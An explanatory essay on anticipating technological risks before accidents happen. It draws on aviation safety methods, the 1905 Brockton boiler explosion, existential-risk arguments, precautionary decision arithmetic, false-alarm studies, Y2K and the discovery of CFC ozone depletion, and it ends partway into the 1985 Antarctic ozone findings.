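# Anticipating technological risks before accidents happen, and the limits of doing so

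## What reactive and proactive safety mean

Reactive safety means finding and removing a technology's hazards after accidents have revealed them, while proactive safety means finding and reducing hazards before they cause an accident. Industrial societies have relied mostly on reactive safety. People died, investigators worked out why, and a legislature or a trade body wrote a rule. How much better anyone can do by thinking ahead is partly a practical question, but it is also a question of epistemology, because it depends on what people can know about harm that has not yet happened.

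### Hazard, risk, accident and precursor

A hazard is a thing or process that can cause harm, whether or not anyone knows it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, defines the term more narrowly in its *Safety Management Manual* (2018), as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident. The manual gives the example of a fifteen-knot wind, which helps an aircraft take off and land when it blows straight down the runway but can push the aircraft off the side when it blows across. ICAO also warns against confusing a hazard with its consequence. For example, a slippery runway is a hazard, and running off the end of it is a consequence.

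Risk is the possibility of harm from a hazard, judged by its likelihood and severity. In the manual's sample scheme, an assessor scores likelihood from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable) and severity from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible). A hazard scored 4B happens occasionally and could cause serious injury. A score of 4B is intolerable under the scheme, so the operator has to reduce the risk or stop the activity.

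An accident is an unintended event in which a hazard does serious harm. A precursor is a minor failure or near miss that shares part of its cause with a possible serious accident. For example, a gust might push a landing aircraft towards the runway's edge before the pilot recovers. Calling this event a precursor involves a judgement about causes, since somebody has to decide that the same gust could have caused a serious accident.

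### The boiler at Brockton

Steam boilers are a standard case of reactive safety. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The typical pressure rating rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and many users, with no consistent guidelines to follow, raised the pressure further. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry and left standards to private bodies.

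On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. According to the New England Historical Society, the operators had just shut down a newer boiler for maintenance and fired up an old one in its place. City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) gives the time of the explosion as 7:50 in the morning and says the factory employed more than 400 people. The most detailed account is The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published a month later in the magazine of the company that had insured and inspected the boiler. About 200 people were in the part of the building that collapsed. Fire broke out within minutes, probably from open gas jets, and reached many of them before rescuers could. Fifty-eight people died and 117 others were injured.

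The factory had several safety precautions. The boiler's maker had tested it in 1891 by filling it with water at 150 pounds per square inch. An inspector examined it on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it safe, and as far as the records show it then stood idle until the day before the explosion. Massachusetts law required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and lets the steam out if the water falls too low. The boiler's plug did not melt, which is good evidence that the water level was adequate. The building also had automatic sprinklers, but their pipes broke when it collapsed. Most of these devices guarded against known ways for a boiler or a building to fail, but the boiler failed in a different way.

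The Locomotive blamed a lap-joint crack. In a lap-joint boiler, the edges of the plates overlap and are riveted together. A crack can start on the inner face of the overlap, where nobody can see it, and run deep into the plate along the seam. It causes no leak until it breaks through. The insurer had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, because its own inspector had passed the boiler. But at the inquest, five boiler experts, including two state inspectors, agreed that no known test could find such a crack. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised that type of boiler.

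Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and the first edition of ASME's national boiler code is dated 1914. For large boiler shells, the code required butt-strap joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted cover strips. The New England Historical Society credits the disaster with both the stricter laws and the national code.

Before the Brockton disaster, lap-joint cracks were already "well-known sources of danger", in The Locomotive's words, and inspectors searched for them. Engineers knew that boilers could fail this way but could not find the cracks in a particular boiler, and manufacturers kept building boilers with lap joints. The disaster gave the public and the legislature a reason to act on what specialists already knew.

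The wreckage also left the cause open to dispute. In 2010 Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast commenting on a reprint of The Locomotive's article, argued that the real cause was punching rivet holes, which hardens the surrounding metal and makes it prone to crack. He pointed out that thousands of lap-seam boilers ran safely, and claimed that British inspectors had recognised the danger of punching by the 1870s. Templin is a hobbyist and relies partly on failure reports he does not name, so his argument would need checking against the engineering record. But it shows that even a reactive rule depends on a theory of what caused the accident. If he is right, the butt-strap rule worked because makers did not, in practice, build butt-strap boilers with plainly punched holes, and not because of the shape of the joint. An inspector who saw the straps no longer had to find out how the maker had formed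 the holes.

### How aviation divides the methods

Aviation regulators have tried to move away from waiting for crashes, and they classify their safety methods with that aim in mind. The aviation reference article *Hazard Identification* quotes an earlier ICAO requirement for a mixture of "reactive, proactive and predictive methods of safety data collection". Many safety courses still teach these three categories, but the fourth edition of ICAO's safety management manual, from 2018, has only two main methods. ICAO planned a fifth edition for late 2025, but its website still presents the fourth.

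In the fourth edition, reactive hazard identification means analysing past events, chiefly by investigating accidents and incidents. Proactive identification means collecting data on lower-consequence events and on how ordinary processes perform, then checking for hazards that could lead to an accident. The data come mainly from flight recorders, staff reports and an airline's own safety monitoring. The edition still mentions prediction, but only to add that analysts can spot adverse trends and make predictions about emerging hazards. The newest standards keep the same two categories. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) requires states to base their safety data systems on both proactive and reactive methods from 26 November 2026.

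Suppose an airline's flight recorders show that crews keep touching down too far along one short runway, though nobody has run off the end. An analyst notices the pattern and works out that a wet surface would leave too little room to stop, so the airline changes the approach procedure. ICAO calls this proactive safety, and it may well save lives. But the analyst is relying on precursors from hundreds of real landings, and the accident she fears is of a familiar kind.

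In its guidance on human performance, ICAO observes that organisations more often collect detailed safety data only after an accident, an incident or a close call.

### From accident to theory

"Proactive" therefore covers activities that differ greatly in how much experience supports them. The grounds for a safety measure can be arranged by how far they are from an accident that has actually happened, and a boiler can serve as the example for each. The water test below is the real one of 1891, and the other examples are illustrations.

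| Ground for the measure | Example | What must be true for the reasoning to hold |
|---|---|---|
| An accident here | A factory owner whose boiler has burst rebuilds with a different type | The investigators found the right cause |
| An accident elsewhere | Another mill replaces its lap-joint boiler after reading about Brockton | The two boilers are alike in the respect that mattered |
| A precursor | An inspector sees a seam leaking and condemns the boiler | The leak comes from a crack that would have grown |
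| An experiment | The maker fills a new boiler with water at 150 pounds per square inch | The test strains the boiler as years of service would |
| Theory alone | An engineer calculates that a hidden crack could burst a boiler that shows no leak | The theory is right and omits nothing important |

Responding to an accident elsewhere can be seen as either reactive or proactive. A mill owner who acts on news of the boiler explosion in Brockton is being proactive about his own boiler, while the industry as a whole is reacting. Precursors, experiments and theory can all warn of a danger before the first accident anywhere, and people call acting on any of them proactive.

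Theory can estimate how deep a crack must be before a boiler plate breaks. Steam at pressure *p* inside a thin cylinder of diameter *D* and wall thickness *t* stretches the wall with a stress of *pD*/2*t*. The Brockton boiler was 72 inches across, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick. At 80 pounds per square inch, the typical rating that ASME gives for 1890, the stress was 80 × 72 ÷ 0.75, or 7,680 pounds per square inch. Boiler steel of the period broke at roughly 55,000, so a sound plate had about a sevenfold margin. A long crack leaves less metal to carry the same load, and the plate breaks when the remaining metal is 7,680 ÷ 55,000, or 14 per cent, of the original thickness, which is about a twentieth of an inch. Until then the plate stays watertight. This estimate leaves out the rivet holes and the bending at the joint, both of which would make the plate fail sooner.

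An engineer could have done this calculation before any boiler had burst at a seam, and she would have learned that the absence of leaks proves little. She would still have relied on experience, because the figure for the strength of steel comes from breaking pieces of steel. "Theory alone" therefore means that nobody has yet seen or tested for this particular harm, even though the reasoning draws on other evidence. Distance from an accident is also a poor measure of how far to trust a warning, because a calculation from well-tested mechanics can be a better guide than a single wreck that is hard to interpret. The calculation doesn't show whether cracks of that depth form in service, or in how many boilers.

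Those gaps make action based on theory alone the hardest to evaluate. People can re-examine a precursor or an experiment. But when they act on theory alone and no accident follows, its absence doesn't show whether they prevented one or responded to a false alarm, a warning acted upon although the hazard was not real or not serious.

Such warnings are hard to fit into ordinary risk assessment. In the sample likelihood scale in ICAO's manual, each of the upper grades combines a forecast with a record of past events. "Remote", scored 3, means unlikely but possible and also "has occurred rarely". "Improbable", scored 2, means very unlikely and also "not known to have occurred". No grade fits when an assessor believes on theoretical grounds that an unprecedented disaster is fairly likely. If she goes by the record, she gives it a 2. With an A for catastrophic severity, the hazard scores 2A, which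 the sample scheme classes as tolerable. After the first such disaster the score becomes 3A, which is intolerable, although the hazard has not changed. ICAO offers the scale only as an example and suggests that organisations with good data could use numbers instead, but a new hazard lacks such data. ICAO also acknowledges that nobody can identify every conceivable hazard, and asks operators for due diligence about those that are "reasonably foreseeable".

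### Crawford's statement of the problem

Jason Crawford, an American writer on the history and philosophy of technological progress, favors new technology. His 2022 essay "Towards a philosophy of safety" treats safety as one of the dimensions along which technology improves, like speed or cost, and gives the steam engine's pressure valve as an example. He grants that much of the improvement in safety came after deaths, and he wants more of it to come before anyone dies.

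Crawford's definition is stricter than ICAO's. Being proactive, he writes, "means identifying risks via theory, ahead of experience". The engineer's calculation fits that definition fully, while the airline analyst's work with landing data fits it only partly. Crawford also says that such work has "inherent epistemic limits", beyond which it is impossible and attempting it becomes prophecy. He takes that word from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who use it for a claim to know a future that depends on knowledge nobody has yet created. Crawford thinks people should do their best to identify risks within those limits.

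His example of the difficulty is X-rays. People could neither see nor feel them, and at first nobody guessed that they might injure. He also describes a different kind of failure, in which people ignore a warning. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's antibiotic properties, foresaw that bacteria could evolve resistance, but doctors overprescribed antibiotics anyway. Brockton was also this kind of failure. The specialists already knew about the crack, so better foresight would not have helped unless somebody had been willing to act on it.

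Crawford calls his essay a sketch, and it only partly answers three questions. The first is why anyone should try to anticipate risks, given how uncertain that is and how well trial and error has worked. Crawford answers briefly that more powerful technology can do more damage, and that people tolerate less risk as life becomes safer. The second is where the limit of anticipation lies, and how anyone could at the time distinguish a warning worth heeding from a prophecy. Crawford acknowledges the limit but doesn't say where it is. The third is what people can do about hazards nobody has imagined. Crawford points to general capabilities such as science, wealth and infrastructure, which make a society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it.

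## The argument for acting before the first accident

Engineers could rewrite the boiler rules after Brockton because the explosion destroyed one factory and everyone else could learn from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody would have that chance after an accident with some technologies. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

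Bostrom argues that people can learn from an error only if they survive it and can still change course, and that some technologies could do harm from which humanity would never recover. If both premises are true, nobody can manage those technologies by waiting for an accident and then correcting the fault. He concludes that people must foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before any accident, since a demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end". He also thinks human instincts are a poor guide here, because they developed in response to dangers such as wild animals, epidemics and car crashes, which left survivors.

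The premises show that trial and error can't control these risks, but the conclusion also depends on foresight being able to control them, which the premises don't establish. Someone who accepted both premises but distrusted foresight could argue against building such technologies at all, though she would still need some foresight to know which ones to avoid.

### Technologies that allow no second try

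Bostrom's list of possible causes of an existential disaster includes self-copying microscopic machines released on purpose, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus, physics experiments at very high energies and something nobody has foreseen. He thinks it would be a mistake to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 per cent, but says that this is a subjective opinion.

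Most technologies don't belong on this list. A burst boiler kills the people around it, and after an aircraft crash the industry can still investigate. Bostrom himself says that a nuclear reactor has no chance of destroying the planet, and that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. So even if his argument is sound, it exempts only a few technologies from trial and error.

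How few technologies could cause an existential catastrophe depends on what "could" means. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if people can't be sure, given what they know, that the outcome would not be terminal. He includes the first atomic bomb test because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although scientists now know that this was physically impossible. By this definition, a technology can qualify simply because people don't know enough about it. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticises this kind of reasoning as a shift from judging how probable a harm is to dwelling on whether it is possible. Bostrom replies that people have to decide on their best current estimate, since they have nothing else to go on. That is a fair reply if somebody has made an estimate, but not if people know only that they can't rule the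 harm out.

The case for acting before the first accident also depends on whether people can learn the same lesson from smaller, less harmful accidents. One of Bostrom's own examples suggests that they can, although he writes that existential risks offer no opportunity to learn from errors. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. Virologists therefore learned something about a possible catastrophe from a precursor that killed only laboratory mice.

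So even if nobody can learn from the final accident, the errors that lead up to it are survivable. How reassuring this is depends on the technology. An error serves as a warning only if it happens before the disaster, shares a cause with it and comes to the attention of someone who understands it. A machine that copies itself in the wild might give no such warning, because the first one to escape could be enough to cause the disaster. Learning can also spread the danger. For example, the mousepox researchers quickly published their work in the open literature. And people may not act on the lesson. Bostrom points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

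### Reasons that apply to ordinary hazards

Jason Crawford gives two reasons for more foresight that don't depend on a threat to the whole species. One is that as the general level of risk falls, it makes sense to tolerate less risk from anything new. A machine that kills one user in a thousand does more harm in a safe country than in a dangerous one, because its victims would otherwise have lived longer. Suppose a person's yearly chance of dying stays constant. Her expected remaining life is then one divided by that chance, which is 50 years at 2 per cent and 100 years at 1 per cent. A single 1-in-1,000 chance of death shortens her expected life by about 18 days in the more dangerous country and about 37 days in the safer one. The reasoning is sound, but it applies just as well to old hazards. It therefore supports spending more on safety of every kind, and on theory only where theory is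 the best way to improve safety.

Crawford's other reason is that more powerful technology can do more damage, as nuclear weapons made total war far more dangerous. The worse a first accident is, the more harm people suffer in learning from it, which is a milder form of Bostrom's argument. However, more powerful technology also helps people repair damage, and Crawford counts wealth and science as protections. His reason therefore holds for technologies that become more destructive faster than people get better at repairing the damage.

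David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a problem of timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Early knowledge of harm is therefore valuable but scarce. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake, rather than rely on better prediction.

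In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas held that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one than to the good one. He argued that evolution works by small steps and can withstand many mistakes, whereas modern technology takes large steps quickly. He also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of future people.

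If people gave the bad forecast all the weight, Jonas's rule would become what decision theorists call maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects maximin for existential risks. Every action leaves some chance of extinction, so the worst case is always the same, and he says maximin would therefore imply that people should enjoy themselves as if extinction were certain. His own rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential disaster. If Jonas's rule means only that the bad forecast deserves extra weight, people need numbers to specify how much.

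### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs 20, in any unit of money, and cuts the risk of an accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Its expected saving is 4 per cent of the harm the accident would do. If that harm is 1,000, the expected saving is 40, which is more than the precaution costs, but if the harm is 300, the expected saving is only 12.

The same formula gives the probability at which the precaution breaks even. With probability *p* and harm *H*, the saving equals the cost when 0.8 × *p* × *H* = 20, so *p* = 25/*H*.

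| Harm from the accident | Expected saving at a 5% risk | Saving minus cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | −8 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 380 | 0.25% |

The break-even figure also shows how many false alarms are worth tolerating. If a regulator receives many warnings of accidents that would each cause harm of 1,000, taking the precaution every time is worthwhile as long as more than one warning in 40 is right. For a harm of 300, more than one in 12 must be right. A policy can therefore be sensible even if most of the warnings behind it turn out to be wrong, though people who judge it by the number of false alarms will think it foolish.

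As the harm grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero, which is Bostrom's argument in numbers. But if the harm is the loss of humanity's entire future, the calculation justifies almost any expense in response to any warning that nobody can prove false, so it can no longer separate good warnings from bad ones. The decision then depends on a very small probability, and often there is no record from which to estimate it. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), two economists, contrast climate change with disease. Doctors can count cases of a disease, but nobody can observe enough changes of global climate to work out how often one goes badly.

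### What waiting is worth

So far the choice has been to act now or never, but people can often wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed this possibility for a natural area that a developer could build on but nobody could restore. The economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. According to a reading list at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, the conclusion is that irreversible development should go more slowly when the area's future value is uncertain.

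Suppose a modified plant could not be recalled once it was growing wild. Releasing it is worth 30, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it will do permanent damage of 500. The expected damage is 25, so an ordinary calculation favours release by 5. Now suppose that a year's trial in a sealed greenhouse would show for certain whether the plant is dangerous, and that the delay would reduce the value of release to 28. Waiting gives a 95 per cent chance of gaining 28 and a 5 per cent chance of cancelling the release and gaining nothing, so its expected value is 26.6, compared with 5 for releasing the plant immediately. If growers could instead recall the plant before it did any damage, they might as well release it at once and learn from the result.

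The same reasoning can also favour delaying a precaution, because the money spent on it usually can't be recovered either. In the example with a harm of 1,000, suppose the 5 per cent is the chance that the hazard is real, and that a real hazard is certain to cause the accident eventually unless someone prevents it. Buying the precaution now is worth 20. Suppose also that a free test will show whether the hazard is real, and that no accident can happen before the result. Waiting is then worth 39, which is 5 per cent of 780 (the 800 saved minus the cost of 20). It is worth more than buying now because there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody will need to buy the precaution.

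The advantage of waiting shrinks if the accident might happen during the test. With a harm of 1,000, waiting is still better until the chance that a real hazard causes an accident before the test ends reaches about 49 per cent. With a harm of 10,000, buying now becomes better once that chance reaches about 5 per cent. This makes Bostrom's point more precise. Even very large harms leave a little room for delay, provided people can learn something safely in the meantime. Waiting has no value if people can learn only from the accident itself.

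### Precautions can do harm

Governments have written a preference for early action into law as the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Stronger versions require whoever promotes an activity to prove that it is safe. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that the principle appears in a growing body of European and national law, and that businesses facing short-term costs have strongly opposed its use.

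The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything. Both regulating and leaving things alone create risks, so a rule against taking any unproven risk rules out both. The Rio version escapes most of this objection, because it removes only one excuse for inaction and asks for measures that are worth their cost. But the calculation should still include the risks a precaution creates. The precaution in the example had a surplus of 20 when the harm was 1,000. If the precaution itself had a 2 per cent chance of causing 1,000 in damage, the surplus would be gone.

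*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, describes an American case in which regulators handled such a trade-off well. Scientists in the 1970s found that nitrites, which producers used to cure bacon, could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute. In 1978 regulators lowered the permitted amount of nitrites rather than banning them, and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable levels of the compounds.

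The response to swine flu in 1976 went worse. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one died after a forced march. The outbreak fitted several theories that experts held at the time, including that major epidemics came every eleven years, which made the next one due in 1977, and that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. President Gerald Ford obtained 135 million dollars from Congress for vaccines and set out to immunise the whole country. The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, officials stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The syndrome affected one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

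One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Manufacturing took months and an injection could not be undone, so there was value in starting production early and waiting to vaccinate. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues rejected the idea, reportedly during a break in the meeting, because people would die while the vaccine was on its way to them. The worry was reasonable, because in 1957 the flu had arrived early and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong. But the episode shows that three theories that agree with each other and with a single outbreak can still be a weak basis for a forecast.

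### How often warnings turn out to be false

Hansen and Tickner tested the claim that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things. Of 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, they accepted only four as false alarms, including swine flu. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few sources, including a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who defended trial and error.

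A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose it. Of the 88 risks, 28 were real, including damage to the ozone layer, and 32 were still undecided. Regulators had never acted in 11 cases. In seven, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, and six were trade-offs like the one over nitrites. The four false alarms were swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with real hazards that regulators ignored.

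The sample can't support a conclusion that broad. It consists of cases that critics happened to complain about, so four out of 88 is not the rate of false alarms among precautions in general. Many cases are also undecided. Leaving out the unregulated cases, the trade-offs and the partly examined dangers gives 64, of which four are false alarms and 32 are still open. Depending on how the open cases turn out, anywhere from 6 to 56 per cent of the 64 could be false alarms.

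Some cases may never be settled, because the standard for declaring something harmless is so hard to meet. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

Replying to an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the study's criteria labelled uncertain risks as real without any demonstrated harm. For example, he said, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values, and disputed statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main result.

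Hansen and Tickner classed acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged some highly sensitive mountain forests. That damage shows the hazard was real, but not that the regulation was worth its cost. In the worked example, an accident with a harm of 300 is also a real risk, but the precaution against it loses money.

False alarms make up a larger share in another count. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, after enough time had passed for the science to settle. According to a review in the magazine Resources, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Valid warnings had more often come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it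 was valid. These signs are useful but fallible, since Rachel Carson, whose warning about the pesticide DDT Mazur discusses, was not working at a research institution.

If Mazur's count is roughly right, false alarms alone are a weak argument against precaution. Even for the accident with a harm of 300, precaution is justified if at least one warning in 12 is correct, and more than half of the warnings he counted were valid. But he counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, whether or not a serious accident would have followed. Many of the warnings in both studies also rested on observations of patients, animals or the environment, so neither study measures how often warnings based on theory alone identify a real hazard.

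### The year-2000 problem

False alarms are hardest to count when the precautions may have worked. The standard example is the year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) notes that by the time politicians took an interest in the late 1990s, it was too late for a cheap solution. This fits the half of Collingridge's dilemma that concerns the expense of late changes, although programmers could have worked out this fault from the beginning.

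Quiggin cites estimates that Y2K preparations cost 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia and as much as 500 billion US dollars worldwide. Much of the pressure to prepare came from corporations and governments that, as Phillimore and Davison (2002) observe in *A precautionary tale*, routinely opposed precaution on environmental issues. Very little happened on 1 January 2000. The most serious computer failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that those who had called the danger exaggerated and those who had spent money on repairs both claimed victory.

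Both sides could do so because both expected a quiet New Year. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that the hazard is equally likely to be serious or trivial. If it is serious, the chance of a quiet New Year is 90 per cent with thorough repairs and 10 per cent with none. If it is trivial, the New Year is quiet either way. After a quiet New Year, she should put the chance that the hazard was serious at 47 per cent if the country made thorough repairs, and at 9 per cent if it made none. Thorough repairs therefore leave almost no evidence at home of how serious the hazard was, and the remaining evidence comes from places that did not make them.

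Italy was the most discussed of these places. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Most experts thought those repairs were inadequate. A semi-official British group warned travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. None of these countries had noticeable failures.

The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) defended the spending by arguing that developing countries and much of eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, according to the official account of the problem, countries with old equipment should have had the worst trouble. Others replied that countries that started late had borrowed solutions from the United States. Quiggin answers that Australia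 could then have done the same and saved its money.

His answer is good advice for one country but would not work for all of them, because somebody had to produce the solutions. If Italian firms used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, Italy was not really unprepared. The comparison suggests that checking everything achieved little more than repairing critical systems and relying on other people's repairs for the rest, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything. Quiggin himself would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the others when they failed.

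Small firms are better evidence, because there were millions of them in the same country and many had not prepared. The American government's Y2K council had expected trouble among the country's 23 million small businesses but received few reports of it. The council attributed this to firms not reporting faults they could fix quickly. In surveys, more than 70 per cent of companies had Y2K faults before the date change, mostly without the public noticing. Quiggin takes this as proof that fixing systems only after they failed worked, and he is probably right about ordinary office systems.

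Y2K failures could also appear early, because many organisations had begun their financial year 2000 during 1999. Quiggin cites a forecast by the consultants Gartner that 35 per cent of all Y2K failures would happen in 1999. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system that year, he argues, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is the best single guess, but seeing no failures doesn't prove that none were likely. If critical failures happen independently, a year with three expected failures will still pass without any about one time in 20. Gartner's forecast put nearly twice as many failures after 1999 as during it, so a 1999 without critical failures was compatible with an expected five or six later. That risk would have justified attention to hospitals and power stations, but hardly to every vending machine.

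Quiggin had been a public sceptic in 1999 and was defending his own forecast, but his complaint that nobody did a serious evaluation is hard to rebut. Australia's official account of the Y2K programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. A government could have tested whether the repairs were necessary by leaving a random sample of systems whose failure would do little harm, such as office printers and door-entry logs, unrepaired and counting how many failed.

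## How a theory can reveal a hazard before anyone is harmed

The year-2000 fault followed from the way programmers stored dates, so anyone who knew the method could predict a failure without having seen one. Other warnings based on theory follow the same pattern. Someone applies an experimentally tested law to a current or planned activity, derives a harmful consequence, and then looks for a part of the reasoning to test before the harm occurs.

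An early test is most useful when it targets the weakest claim behind a warning. Suppose a warning depends on four independent claims, all of which must be true for the harm to follow. A researcher thinks three of them are each 90 per cent likely to be true and the fourth is 30 per cent likely, so the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22 per cent. Confirming the doubtful claim would raise that chance to 73 per cent, and refuting it would lower it to zero. Confirming one of the other claims would raise it only to 24 per cent.

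However, this calculation covers only the route to harm that she has thought of. Refuting one claim doesn't prove the activity safe, because it might do damage in some other way. Even if she confirms all four claims, they don't show how large the damage will be.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that came onto the market around 1930 as refrigerants. Many refrigerators of the time used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks had killed people. CFCs didn't burn, were barely toxic and hardly reacted with anything. Judged by their accident record, they were among the chemical industry's safest products. By 1972 manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, chiefly for aerosol cans and refrigeration.

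In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to work out what happened to these gases after their release. Measurements showed that the air contained roughly as much CFC as industry had ever produced, so nothing was removing it quickly. Rain could not wash CFCs out, because they barely dissolve in water. The oceans did not seem to be absorbing much, and living things were unlikely to break them down fast. Sunlight near the ground passes through them without breaking them down. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up.

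Sunlight is different there. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light before it reaches the ground. A diagram by Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, puts the cutoff at a wavelength of about 290 nanometres. The shorter wavelengths that can break up a CFC molecule are therefore missing near the ground, but some of them are present above about 20 kilometres. When they strike the molecule they knock off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

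Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide. In the second, chlorine monoxide gives that oxygen to a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. Together, the reactions turn ozone and free oxygen atoms into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chlorine leaves the cycle when it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can release it.

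Molina and Rowland estimated the scale of the problem with fairly simple arithmetic. If industry releases a gas at a steady rate and each molecule lasts on average for *L* years, the amount in the air grows until it equals *L* years of releases. The air then held about five years' worth of CFCs, and they calculated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. Steady releases would therefore raise the amount to roughly 10 to 30 times its level in the early 1970s. At that point CFCs would release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above every square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Other scientists had estimated that the same number of nitric oxide molecules a second, from aircraft in the stratosphere, would destroy 6 per cent of the ozone. Nitrogen oxides attack ozone through a similar cycle, and chlorine monoxide completes the slow step about six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does.

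They also saw that waiting to measure a loss of ozone before acting would allow more damage. CFCs take years to rise into the stratosphere, so once ozone began to fall, it would probably keep falling for some time after people cut emissions, and natural recovery could take as long as the gases last.

Several parts of the theory could be tested quickly. In 1975 balloon measurements showed that CFCs became scarcer with height in the stratosphere, as they should if sunlight was destroying them there. In 1976 instruments detected chlorine monoxide, another prediction of the theory. The eventual loss of ozone was much harder to estimate. The American National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued releases would destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, because chemists kept remeasuring the speeds of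 the reactions. Scientists could not yet check these estimates by measuring ozone, since the amount overhead varies naturally with season and latitude by far more than a few per cent. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, when only some steps in the theory had been confirmed.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. In earlier models, the largest losses occurred about 40 kilometres up and developed over decades. The Antarctic loss occurred much lower in the stratosphere and within weeks each spring.

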